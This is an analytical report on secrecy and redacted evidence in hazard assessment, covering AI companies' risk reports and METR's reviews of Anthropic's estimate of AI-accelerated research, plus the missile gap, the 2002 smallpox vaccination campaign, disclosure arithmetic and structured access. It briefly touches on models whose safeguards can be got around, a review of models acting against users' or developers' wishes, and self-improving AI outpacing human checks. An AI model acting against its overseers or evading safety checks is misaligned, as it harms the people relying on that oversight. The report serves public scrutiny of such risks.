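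Limits on research would also make the new standards harder to judge. Valsorda took some comfort from the lattice papers because they suggested that AI companies had attacked ML-KEM and ML-DSA and found nothing worse. CIRG asked the companies to share more such evidence, including what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. If companies stop looking for attacks, or can report only what the NSA clears, a year without a published attack will be much weaker evidence that the standards are safe.

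## Redacted evidence in AI capability and risk reports

The encryption weaknesses were in systems that other people had designed. AI companies also report on the dangers of their own products. They run those tests themselves, choose what to publish, and may lose business if the results are bad. Most of the leading companies publish a "model report", also called a system card, with each major release, and some publish separate risk reports. The public may see only one sentence about months of work in these documents.

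### From a test score to a public sentence

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. Staff at the AI company interpret the results in an internal report, someone removes the sensitive parts, and the company publishes a summary of the rest.

Suppose a company tests a new model on 100 questions about virology experiments, on which human specialists average 50 correct answers. With its safeguards on, the model refuses 40 questions and gets 36 of the rest right. With the safeguards off, it gets 60 right. The company can truthfully write that the model scored below specialists, but anyone who gets around the safeguards will have a model that scores above them. The margin of error on the higher score is about 10 points either way, so even that score is barely distinguishable from the specialists'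 average, and may not be distinguishable at all if the company tested only five specialists.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist of what readers need to judge such a claim. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers sets of test questions about chemistry and biology, though most of it would suit other subjects. Its requirements can be matched to the steps between running the test and publishing the claim.

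| Step | What readers can lose | What STREAM asks companies to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test | How hard the testers pushed the model, and with which safeguards on | Exact model version, active safeguards, prompting methods, number of questions and runs |
| Internal report | Doubts and disagreements among staff | Results that would have changed the conclusion, notable disagreements, time allowed for interpretation |
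| Redaction | Details that might help an attacker | A sample question and answer, or a statement from an independent body that has seen what is missing |
| Summary | How close the result came to the danger line | Scores with their uncertainty, human scores for comparison, and how the evidence supports the conclusion |

Secrecy about hazards explains only some of the gaps in reports. McCaslin and colleagues point out that companies often write these reports quickly, on commercial schedules, and leave out basic facts about method. For example, OpenAI changed a published multiple-choice test into an open-ended one for its o3 model. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but readers could not compare the score with earlier ones without knowing exactly what had changed.

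*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, all written before the checklist existed. Each contained useful details that the others lacked, but all three provided little detail on sample questions and test conditions. A sample question might be hazardous to publish, but the number of attempts the model got at each question hardly could be.

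STREAM grades only the reporting of a test, so a company could get full marks for a clear account of a bad one. It also can't catch errors in a company's summary of unpublished data. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, found such an error in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic had cited a survey of its staff in arguing that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. With access to unpublished material, METR discovered that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to show much about the risk.

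A report can leave out most of its evidence without redacting any text. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that the public could see only in summary, although Anthropic had not asked for any specific redactions that METR needed to comment on. METR agreed with the report's conclusion because its own tests and what had happened in the months since the model's release supported it. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed.

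### Anthropic's biology claims of 2023 and a later trial

In July 2023, Anthropic announced that it had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, testing what someone could learn about biological weapons from its models. It concluded that the help an attacker could get from the models was probably small but growing fast. The same week, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might supply the steps that attackers could not work out for themselves. Anthropic did not publish the data behind these statements.

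The essay *Propaganda or Science* (2023), published under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, followed up every citation about biological risk in a policy paper that argued against making the most capable models freely downloadable. It found that the best evidence was Anthropic's statements, which nobody outside the company could check. The rest led back to a single experiment in which people used chatbots, with no control group working without them. Such an experiment can show that people learned something alarming, but not that they would have failed to learn it from a search engine.

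A reader who counted the paper's citations would have overestimated how much separate evidence it had. But the essay does not show that the risk was small, and Anthropic had a plausible safety reason for keeping its transcripts private. Anthropic could still have published the number of questions, the scores and a comparison with people using only the internet, which would have helped readers far more than attackers.

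*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reported a controlled trial of 153 novices. Most forecasters failed to predict its results. The team ran the trial because written tests cannot measure hands-on skill, or whether beginners know how to get good advice from a chatbot. They registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the participants' work.

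Only nine people completed all the main tasks, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without it, so the result proves little. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better. A trial this size would detect a doubling of the completion rate, from 6 to 12 per cent, only about a quarter of the time. The AI group did somewhat better on four of five individual tasks. In the clearest case, growing cells, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it, though chance could explain that gap too. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

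The trial rules out a dramatic benefit to novices from mid-2025 models on this set of tasks, but little else. It did not test people with some laboratory training, who may know better what to ask, and it covered only the laboratory part of an attack. It therefore doesn't refute what Amodei told the Senate, but unlike his testimony, it gives outsiders a result they can use to debate how far he was right.

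### A factor of two

Companies also measure how much AI speeds up their own research. If each model helps build a better one, progress could become too fast for anyone to check the results. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and when AI is a plausible cause.

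In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report. There was also a private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version described a substantial speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

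According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was literally consistent with the private estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But if the errors in such an estimate were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be a little under half. Anthropic thought its estimate probably ran high. If it therefore believed that the true figure was around 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3, it would still have had to allow about a one in four chance that the figure exceeded 2. A reader told "not yet" would probably have guessed a much lower chance.

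Anthropic did give the public some warning. SiliconANGLE quotes the report as saying, about the threshold, that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) also reported the company's remark that it was seeing signs of acceleration. Readers could tell that Anthropic had become less confident, but not that its central estimate was almost at the threshold.

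In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. The gap between the two versions therefore mattered more for when the warning should have been given than for the immediate danger. METR's review came out on 5 November, twelve weeks after the public report. If research was moving at twice its old speed, Anthropic made as much progress in those twelve weeks as it used to make in 24.

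It is hard to see what the softer public wording protected. "Plausibly above 2" contains no method a rival could copy. Publishing that phrase might encourage rivals to invest more in automating their research, but so would the public statement that AI was already making Anthropic's research significantly faster.

### METR's estimate for October

On the same day, METR published a second, larger study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes its methods. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models.

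Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. They guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can examine one part of the case, a benchmark index that combines scores from many tests. The index is Anthropic's version of one designed by the research group Epoch AI.

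| Benchmark analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of which models to include or the analysts' assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which makes the later acceleration look larger. A sceptic who had only the benchmark could reasonably believe that progress had sped up by 20 or 30 per cent.

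In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR included a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the content. It thought readers therefore had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

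The hidden evidence seems to have done more to convince METR that the acceleration was real, and that AI was driving it, than to establish its size. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both uncertain how to put it together. The range of speeds that would not have surprised METR, from 1.3 to 3, is about as wide as the range of benchmark results.

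Disclosure changed the public picture in one respect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could interpret the data as a single jump with no lasting change in the trend. That interpretation became harder to defend once METR included models that Anthropic had used internally but never released, and by his account the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The extra data points did little to help rivals build anything.

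Mowshowitz also mistakenly calls METR's range of 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval. METR described these as figures that would not surprise its staff, and gave no probability that the true value lay between them.

### What outsiders built on the estimate

Several well-informed outsiders drew larger conclusions from METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's doubling with its guess about AI's share and calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They had been forecasting when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. The most bullish of them had given this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. Five days after METR's report, all of them thought it likely in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

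Cotra works at METR, but she had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report. She reasoned backwards from the doubling to the amount of help that researchers must be getting. A model's ability depends on computing power as well as on better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, a doubling of overall progress requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and in her simple model the rate of discovery goes up with the square root of each:

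rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

Making discoveries two to three times as fast with the same computing power therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Discoveries also get harder once the easy ones are made, so she raised her guess to about ten times. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff had said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work.

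The agreement between ten and twelve is weak support for either figure. Cotra says that substantially more or less than ten is plausible. Staff voted in the polls with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already criticized how Anthropic reported an earlier survey of this kind, and asked the company to say what it believed about productivity and why, even if it had to redact some of the reasons.

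The missing evidence matters most for forecasts. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks that could stop research from speeding up further, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. Cotra and Lifland's group had to make assumptions about these bottlenecks instead. If the hidden analysis shows a serious one, their forecasts are too alarming. METR publicly concluded that it had observed no serious bottleneck, but outsiders cannot see how hard it looked or how close any bottleneck came to being serious.

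Mowshowitz changed his mind only a little. He argued that people inside the companies had been saying for months that their private information was alarming, and that nobody should have expected it to look reassuring. He had treated those earlier statements as strong evidence. Many others had discounted them because they came from interested parties, so an independent reviewer with access gave those people much more reason to change their estimates.

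Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. Earlier that week the company had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

### Dangerous to share, or just valuable

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions would make METR's findings harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them, saying the missing details could help rivals speed up and were also commercially valuable.

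Anthropic's fullest defence is a letter of 4 December to a committee of the British House of Commons that had asked for the unredacted report (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White refused to supply it, writing that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. She called the difficulty of verifying METR's work a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess, and pointed to Amodei's public calls for companies to slow down and for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself.

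If AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous, then a description of how to get the most out of it is an information hazard, because publication would spread it to every developer, including careless ones. Someone who shares Amodei's worry about the pace of progress should not want rivals to have it. But the description is also worth a lot of money, which makes it what Bostrom calls an intellectual property hazard to Anthropic, whether or not it endangers anyone else. The people who could misuse the information are largely the same people who could use it to compete with Anthropic, so each redaction serves both safety and Anthropic's commercial interests.

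Anthropic's conduct in other cases offers some evidence of what it redacts. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed a different part of the August report, on whether models might act against their users' or developers' wishes. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review and did neither. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Anthropic also let METR publish the finding that it had plausibly crossed its threshold in the summer. This suggests that Anthropic is more inclined to redact what would help rivals than what would embarrass it, although the October reviewers had worked only from the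 internal report and so had less to reveal.

That pattern doesn't show whether the motive is safety or commercial advantage, because either would lead a company to hide useful techniques. A better test would be whether Anthropic gives anything up. A laboratory that considers a technique too dangerous for others to know has some reason to limit its own use of it. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic was holding back a powerful internal model but not slowing development broadly. White says the company has since begun taking voluntary steps towards the principles in Amodei's latest essay. Until outsiders can see how much Anthropic gives up by taking those steps, the commercial motive explains the redactions at least as well as the safety one.

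The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026) that the company's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI firms put competition ahead of public safety. He accepted the case for not publishing commercial secrets but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A parliamentary committee does not train AI models, so Anthropic's two reasons would apply only if the copy leaked. How much weight to give that risk depends on how many people would see the copy and under what conditions.

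## How distorted estimates affect priorities

Governments and funders divide their money among threats partly according to how likely and how severe they think each one is. Overestimating a threat draws money and staff away from other problems, while underestimating it leaves people unprepared. Two American cases, the "missile gap" of the late 1950s and the smallpox vaccination campaign of 2002–2003, are well enough documented to compare the estimates with what investigators later found. The secrets in both cases were mostly about what another country had, not how to build a weapon, so neither is strictly a case of hazard secrecy. But as with hazard secrecy, the people who had to act on the estimates could not see the evidence.

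### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile, and within weeks the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. US intelligence agencies had to forecast how many of these missiles the Soviets would soon have ready. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a file of once-secret papers, gives the agencies' joint estimates.

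| Date of estimate | Soviet missiles or launchers | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | September 1961 |

Even the last figure was somewhat too high. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that the Soviets had deployed two missiles by the end of 1960, when the CIA had expected 36, and that they never had more than the United States during the supposed gap. The February 1960 forecast was therefore at least five times too high. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* shows that every member of the board responsible for these estimates thought a force of more than 200 unlikely. They were right, but the bottom of their range was far above the true number.

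Soviet secrecy caused much of the error. American agencies could not watch the vast areas where the Soviets might have put missiles, so analysts decided that seeing no missiles did not mean there were none. That was reasonable at the time. If the Soviets had ten launch sites scattered at random and American photographs covered 5 per cent of the possible locations, there would be a 60 per cent chance of missing all ten. If the photographs covered half of the locations, the chance would be about one in a thousand.

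Satellites gave the agencies that kind of coverage. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that the first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, narrowed the uncertainty, but that only a mission in late 1961 proved the unexplored parts of Siberia were not full of missiles. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird, 2013) also credits the U-2 spy plane, since the CIA had few well-placed human sources in the Soviet Union.

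Missing evidence explains why the agencies were uncertain, but not why they guessed so high. Their analysts expected a large, steady build-up because the Soviets seemed able to carry one out and had good reason to. They later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model. British analysts came closer to the truth with much the same raw intelligence, so different assumptions would have helped even without satellites. The Americans did have critics with access to the intelligence, since the CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958–59 and any agency on the board could record a dissent. The Army often dissented in favor of lower estimates, and the Air Force in favor of higher ones.

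Politics made the high figures more influential. According to the Arms Control Association, the Air Force stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, and John F. Kennedy relied on the Air Force's numbers in his campaign for president. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Until January 1960 the US Defense Department also told Congress how many missiles the Soviets could theoretically build, not how many they probably would. People compared that number with what the United States planned to build.

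American secrecy mattered mostly because it hid how weak the evidence was. The estimates were secret, but the government's defenders and critics both used their conclusions in public, and voters heard the numbers during the 1960 election without being told how uncertain they were. In February 1961 the CIA's Sherman Kent drafted a secret briefing note that called the evidence on Soviet missile production "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the threat was too important for them to refuse.

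Military planners wanted estimates of Soviet forces so they could decide what to build. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed to build such a large nuclear arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He meant uncertainty about what the Soviets might build later, which continued after the missile gap had disappeared. The mistaken forecasts of the 1950s therefore account for only part of the spending.

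### The smallpox vaccination campaign

Smallpox was eradicated by 1980, but some experts feared that hostile states had kept the virus. In December 2002, President George W. Bush announced a programme to vaccinate Americans against it. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) describes three phases: about 500,000 health workers in 30 days, then up to 10 million health and emergency workers, and finally any members of the public who insisted. GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), a review by congressional auditors, reports that only about 6 per cent of the first group had received the vaccine ten weeks after vaccination began. By the end of 2004, the programme had still vaccinated fewer than 40,000 people.

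The government did not share the intelligence behind the policy with the public or the workers who would have to respond to an attack, but some of it leaked. CIDRAP's *CIA believes four nations have secret smallpox virus stocks, report says* (2002) summarises a Washington Post story about a CIA briefing, which rated the evidence of hidden stocks as very high quality for Russia, good for Iraq and France, and medium for North Korea. France denied having any. Government Executive's *HHS official says threat of smallpox attack low* (2002) quotes D. A. Henderson, a federal health official who had led the eradication campaign, calling the information on where the virus might be "simply not terribly good".

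A secret intelligence estimate put the chance that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme at about even. CBS News' *No Evidence Iraq Had Smallpox* reports that American specialists searched for three months after the 2003 invasion and found no sign of smallpox. The CIA had believed that Iraq was refurbishing one laboratory, partly because satellites had spotted trucks there. The searchers found the laboratory covered in cobwebs, and the trucks belonged to scrap thieves. One failed search cannot show that even odds were wrong, but *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that a Senate committee found the estimate's main judgments about Iraq's weapons overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence.

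Secrecy left health workers unable to compare the risk of an attack with the known risks of the vaccine. Even the government's vaccine advisers had heard only that the threat was "low but not zero", their chairman, John Modlin, said in a briefing quoted in the Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*. In June 2002 he suggested vaccinating up to 20,000 people. That October the advisers raised the figure to 500,000, because patients would probably go to the nearest emergency department instead of a designated smallpox hospital. Modlin called the new figure a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation, based on about 100 workers at each of 5,100 hospitals. The White House had already suggested the same number, so some people suspected pressure.

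The government's silence about the smallpox threat made people both sceptical and afraid. The president of one large hospital system told the Institute of Medicine that he lacked the evidence to justify vaccinating even 100 people, but that his staff wondered whether someone had made a weapon the government was not telling them about. A university health system decided to vaccinate only if a case appeared anywhere in the world, the government gave it evidence of a serious risk, or someone found the virus outside the two laboratories authorised to hold it.

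Many health workers also distrusted the campaign because they linked it to the approaching war with Iraq. In Germany, a health ministry report had claimed that Iraq had smallpox. OODA Loop, a security news site, reports that the ministry later said it had written this to support its requests for vaccine money, and denied that German intelligence had any such evidence.

People also had ordinary reasons to refuse the vaccine. The government had no compensation plan for injuries until April 2003, and hospitals worried about infecting vulnerable patients. In late March, officials reported three fatal heart attacks among vaccinated people. Researchers later found no more heart attacks than expected by chance, but the vaccine seemed to cause some cases of heart inflammation. Vaccinations fell from 3,000 to 5,000 a week to a few hundred a week by the end of April.

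But the heart cases cannot explain why the campaign missed its target. At 5,000 people a week, the first phase would have taken 100 weeks instead of 30 days. In two surveys in late 2002, 61 and 73 per cent of health workers, mostly from emergency departments, said they were willing to be vaccinated, so the health professions had not been opposed from the start. The Institute of Medicine blames poor participation largely on the government's failure to explain its reasons. That is plausible, but the lack of compensation and the gap between what people say in surveys and what they do could also account for much of the shortfall. The armed forces, which could order vaccination, had vaccinated more than 450,000 people by late June 2003.

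The campaign disrupted other programmes even though few people took part. In a March 2003 survey, 79 per cent of local health agencies said that it had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism. Some delayed childhood immunisations, and one county struggled to control a tuberculosis outbreak while its staff were busy with smallpox. If officials had published the even odds for Iraq and the circumstantial evidence behind them, still fewer people might have volunteered, but local agencies could have argued more strongly that the smaller programme their colleagues had first recommended was enough.

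### Defences that do not depend on the secret

Some people in biosecurity say they face a similar problem today. Newcomers cannot rank threats that nobody will describe to them, or judge whether biology deserves more attention than other dangers, so they may adopt the short list of projects that senior colleagues approve of. If advocates who know the secrets cannot tell officials why they recommend a policy, the officials cannot check the reasoning for mistakes and may start to suspect the advocates' motives.

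Bakerlee and Alexanian reply that funders can support cleaner air and protective equipment without knowing the secret, because both work against many pathogens. The same is true of broad monitoring, which means sequencing the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, and looking for anything unusual rather than for a pathogen chosen in advance. All of these would also help against natural outbreaks. The smallpox vaccine, by contrast, was worth its risks and costs only if someone was likely enough to release smallpox.

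This reply is most convincing for defences that are cheap or useful every year. Powered respirators for 1 per cent of the world's population, about 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each and last about five years. A stockpile that prevented $10 trillion of losses in a pandemic too severe for ordinary masks would pay for itself only if the yearly chance of that pandemic was above 0.08 per cent. Someone who puts the chance at 0.3 per cent should buy the respirators, and someone who puts it at 0.01 per cent should not. If they disagree because evidence was withheld, agreeing that respirators work against every airborne germ will not settle whether to buy them.

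A funder who does not know the withheld details can still choose some good projects by supporting broad defences, which work against many threats. But the funder cannot tell how much to spend on these defences, or whether the secret threat is one they would not stop, such as an attack on crops.

### When disclosure pays

Disclosing a hazard is worthwhile when

loss averted by better defence and better allocation > added chance of misuse × damage.

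Bakerlee and Alexanian calculate only the right-hand side in their example of the unpublished weapon design, which accounts for 5 per cent of the total risk. Withholding the design leaves 20 years of exposure, because it becomes public in year ten anyway, while publishing it today leaves 30. Each year of exposure contributes 0.25 per cent of the total risk.

To include the left-hand side, suppose defenders need five years to prepare once they know about the design, and can then stop 80 per cent of attacks. A defended year is then as dangerous as a fifth of an undefended one. The table gives the total exposure over the 30 years, in undefended years.

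| Choice | No defence works | Defence stops 80% after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing until year ten | 20 | 8 |
| Publish now | 30 | 10 |
| Brief defenders privately now, with no leak | 20 | 4 |

With silence, for example, the design becomes known and five undefended years follow, then 15 defended years, which count as three undefended ones. Publishing now is worse than silence in both columns. Defenders will learn of the design in year ten anyway, so publishing now only adds ten years in which attackers also have it.

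A private briefing works best if a defence is possible, because the defence is ready before the design becomes public. An immediate leak would have the same result as publishing. With these numbers, a briefing is better than silence unless the chance of an immediate leak is above two in three. If no defence works, a briefing has no benefit, and any chance of a leak makes it worse than silence.

All of this assumes that no attacker has the design before year ten. If attackers already have it, silence leaves 15 undefended years and 15 defended ones, a total of 18, whereas publishing still gives 10. Publishing then beats silence if the chance that attackers already have the design is above 20 per cent, which is the share of attacks that the defence would fail to stop. The chance would have to be above 5 per cent for a defence that stops 95 per cent of attacks, and above 90 per cent for one that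 stops only 10 per cent.

So the result depends mainly on how well the defence works and how likely it is that attackers already know. Both factors often support disclosing software flaws, because patches work well and other people often rediscover the flaws. Neither reason may apply to a new pathogen design. However, the calculation slightly overstates the case for publishing, because it assumes that a design is as dangerous when one secret group knows it as when everyone does.

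Publishing could still reduce the total risk if it led funders to choose better projects. In the right-hand column, publishing adds two years without a defence against the design compared with silence, which raises the total risk by 0.5 per cent. Better projects would outweigh this if they cut the other 95 per cent of the risk by a little over half a per cent. If no defence against the design works, they would have to cut that 95 per cent by about 2.6 per cent.

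Those are small improvements for a field whose estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten, as the missile forecasts were. But Bakerlee and Alexanian doubt that the details of one speculative threat would change many priorities, and the missile gap partly supports their view. New photographs corrected that estimate, while publishing the old evidence might have shown people how weak it was without giving them the right number. An expert could also provide some of the benefit of disclosure by publishing a secret threat's share of the total risk without describing the threat.

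### RAND's scoring system

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for making such decisions at RAND's biosecurity centre. Researchers answer 10 questions before they submit a proposal and another 16 once the project is under way, then repeat both sets at the end. They describe who might misuse the findings, how much harm that could cause, and what good the findings could do, and they score the likelihood and consequences of misuse from 1 to 5. Managers average the scores and use a five-by-five grid to place the project in one of four groups.

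| Risk group | Suggested action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Publish without hazardous parts, such as the method |
| High | Share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

For instance, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences falls in the intermediate group. The assessment starts before the research begins, so the researchers can still change the project or drop it. This is a clear advantage over the bird flu case, in which the advisory board saw the papers only after the experiments were finished.

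The grid is much less useful for very unlikely catastrophes. RAND adapted its likelihood scale from one that US intelligence agencies use and merged the two lowest ranges, so a score of 1 covers any likelihood up to about 20 per cent. Suppose the total risk in Bakerlee and Alexanian's example is 3 per cent over 30 years. The design's share is then 0.15 per cent if nobody publishes it early and 0.225 per cent if someone does. Both get a score of 1, so the grid does not reflect the added risk from early publication. The design would probably fall in the intermediate group, where the suggested action is to publish without the method, even if the idea alone would be enough for a skilled attacker.

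Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the grid can treat chances of 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent alike, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. They recommend calculating the expected harm directly in such cases, but that requires the kind of probability that experts disagree about most. The grid also scores only the danger. Managers have to use the researchers' written answers to weigh the benefits, so two managers could agree on every score and still reach different decisions.

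RAND's managers can ask independent experts for advice on difficult cases, but they keep every decision inside the centre. One expert RAND consulted warned that information is very difficult to control once the government has it, even when it is meant only for people who need it. If that is right, the chance of a leak from a private briefing may be high enough to matter, and a manager with no record of past leaks can only guess how high it is.

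## Giving vetted reviewers access to withheld evidence

People who hold hazardous evidence can give a few chosen experts structured access to it, which means letting them examine it under set conditions instead of publishing it. The experts can then report what they think of it. Kaminsky's phone call to two sceptics was an informal version of this.

Toby Shevlane proposed structured access for AI in 2022. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines it as controlled access to a model through an interface that lets people do more with the model while protecting against misuse. For example, a tester might examine a model on the company's own servers without being able to copy it. The same approach can work for data, laboratory methods and internal reports.

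The public often learns little more than that the reviewers agreed. How much their agreement should reassure anyone depends on who picked them, what they saw, how long they had, who could redact their report, and what they could say afterwards.

### How the terms change what agreement means

In an invented example, a company claims that its product is safe, and a reader gives the claim a 50 per cent chance of being sound. An independent reviewer with all the evidence and plenty of time would endorse 90 per cent of sound claims and 10 per cent of unsound ones. The reviewer's endorsement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the reader's estimate to 90 per cent. Each later row of the table worsens one of these conditions.

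| Terms of the review | Chance of public agreement if the claim is sound | If it is unsound | Reader's estimate after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, fully informed, unhurried | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Company picks a sympathetic reviewer | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| Reviewer sees half of the evidence | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| Reviewer is rushed and misses more faults | 90% | 40% | 69% |
| Company can edit one in three bad verdicts to look like agreement | 93% | 40% | 70% |
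| Company tries three reviewers and publishes only agreement | 99.9% | 27% | 79% |

The third row assumes that half of all faults lie in evidence the reviewer never sees, and that the reviewer endorses claims with these hidden faults as readily as sound ones. Poor review conditions also compound, so a rushed reviewer with half of the evidence would raise the reader's estimate only from 50 to 58 per cent.

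The last row applies only if the company hires several reviewers. If everyone knows it hired only one, its right to block an unfavorable review does not make a published favorable one less convincing. But readers should then worry if no review appears.

### The DNA-screening data held by IBBIS

Companies that make DNA to order use software to spot dangerous requests. In a confidential project that began in late 2023, Microsoft researchers found in computer tests that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern, such as the poison ricin, so that the software missed them. The team then worked in private for ten months with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and others to improve the screening, and delayed publication until the improvements were in wide use, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, by its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Coordinated disclosure suited this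 case better than it suits most biological threats, because the weakness was in software that could be patched.

The team also consulted government agencies and biosecurity specialists about what to publish. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint. When the paper appeared in Science in October 2025, the sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

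IBBIS holds the material in several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved applicants sign a usage agreement with confidentiality terms before they receive anything. Material can be declassified if the risk falls, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft believes no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access before. The lack of such a channel was one reason the bird flu papers were published in full in 2012.

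Other scientists therefore have a way to check Microsoft's claim, which they lacked for the botulinum toxin in 2013. In its account, Microsoft gives no figures for applications, approvals, refusals or repeated experiments, and does not say whether the confidentiality terms would let a researcher announce that the paper was wrong. If the terms forbid this, the public might hear only from researchers who confirmed the paper. IBBIS could publish its terms and yearly totals without helping an attacker.

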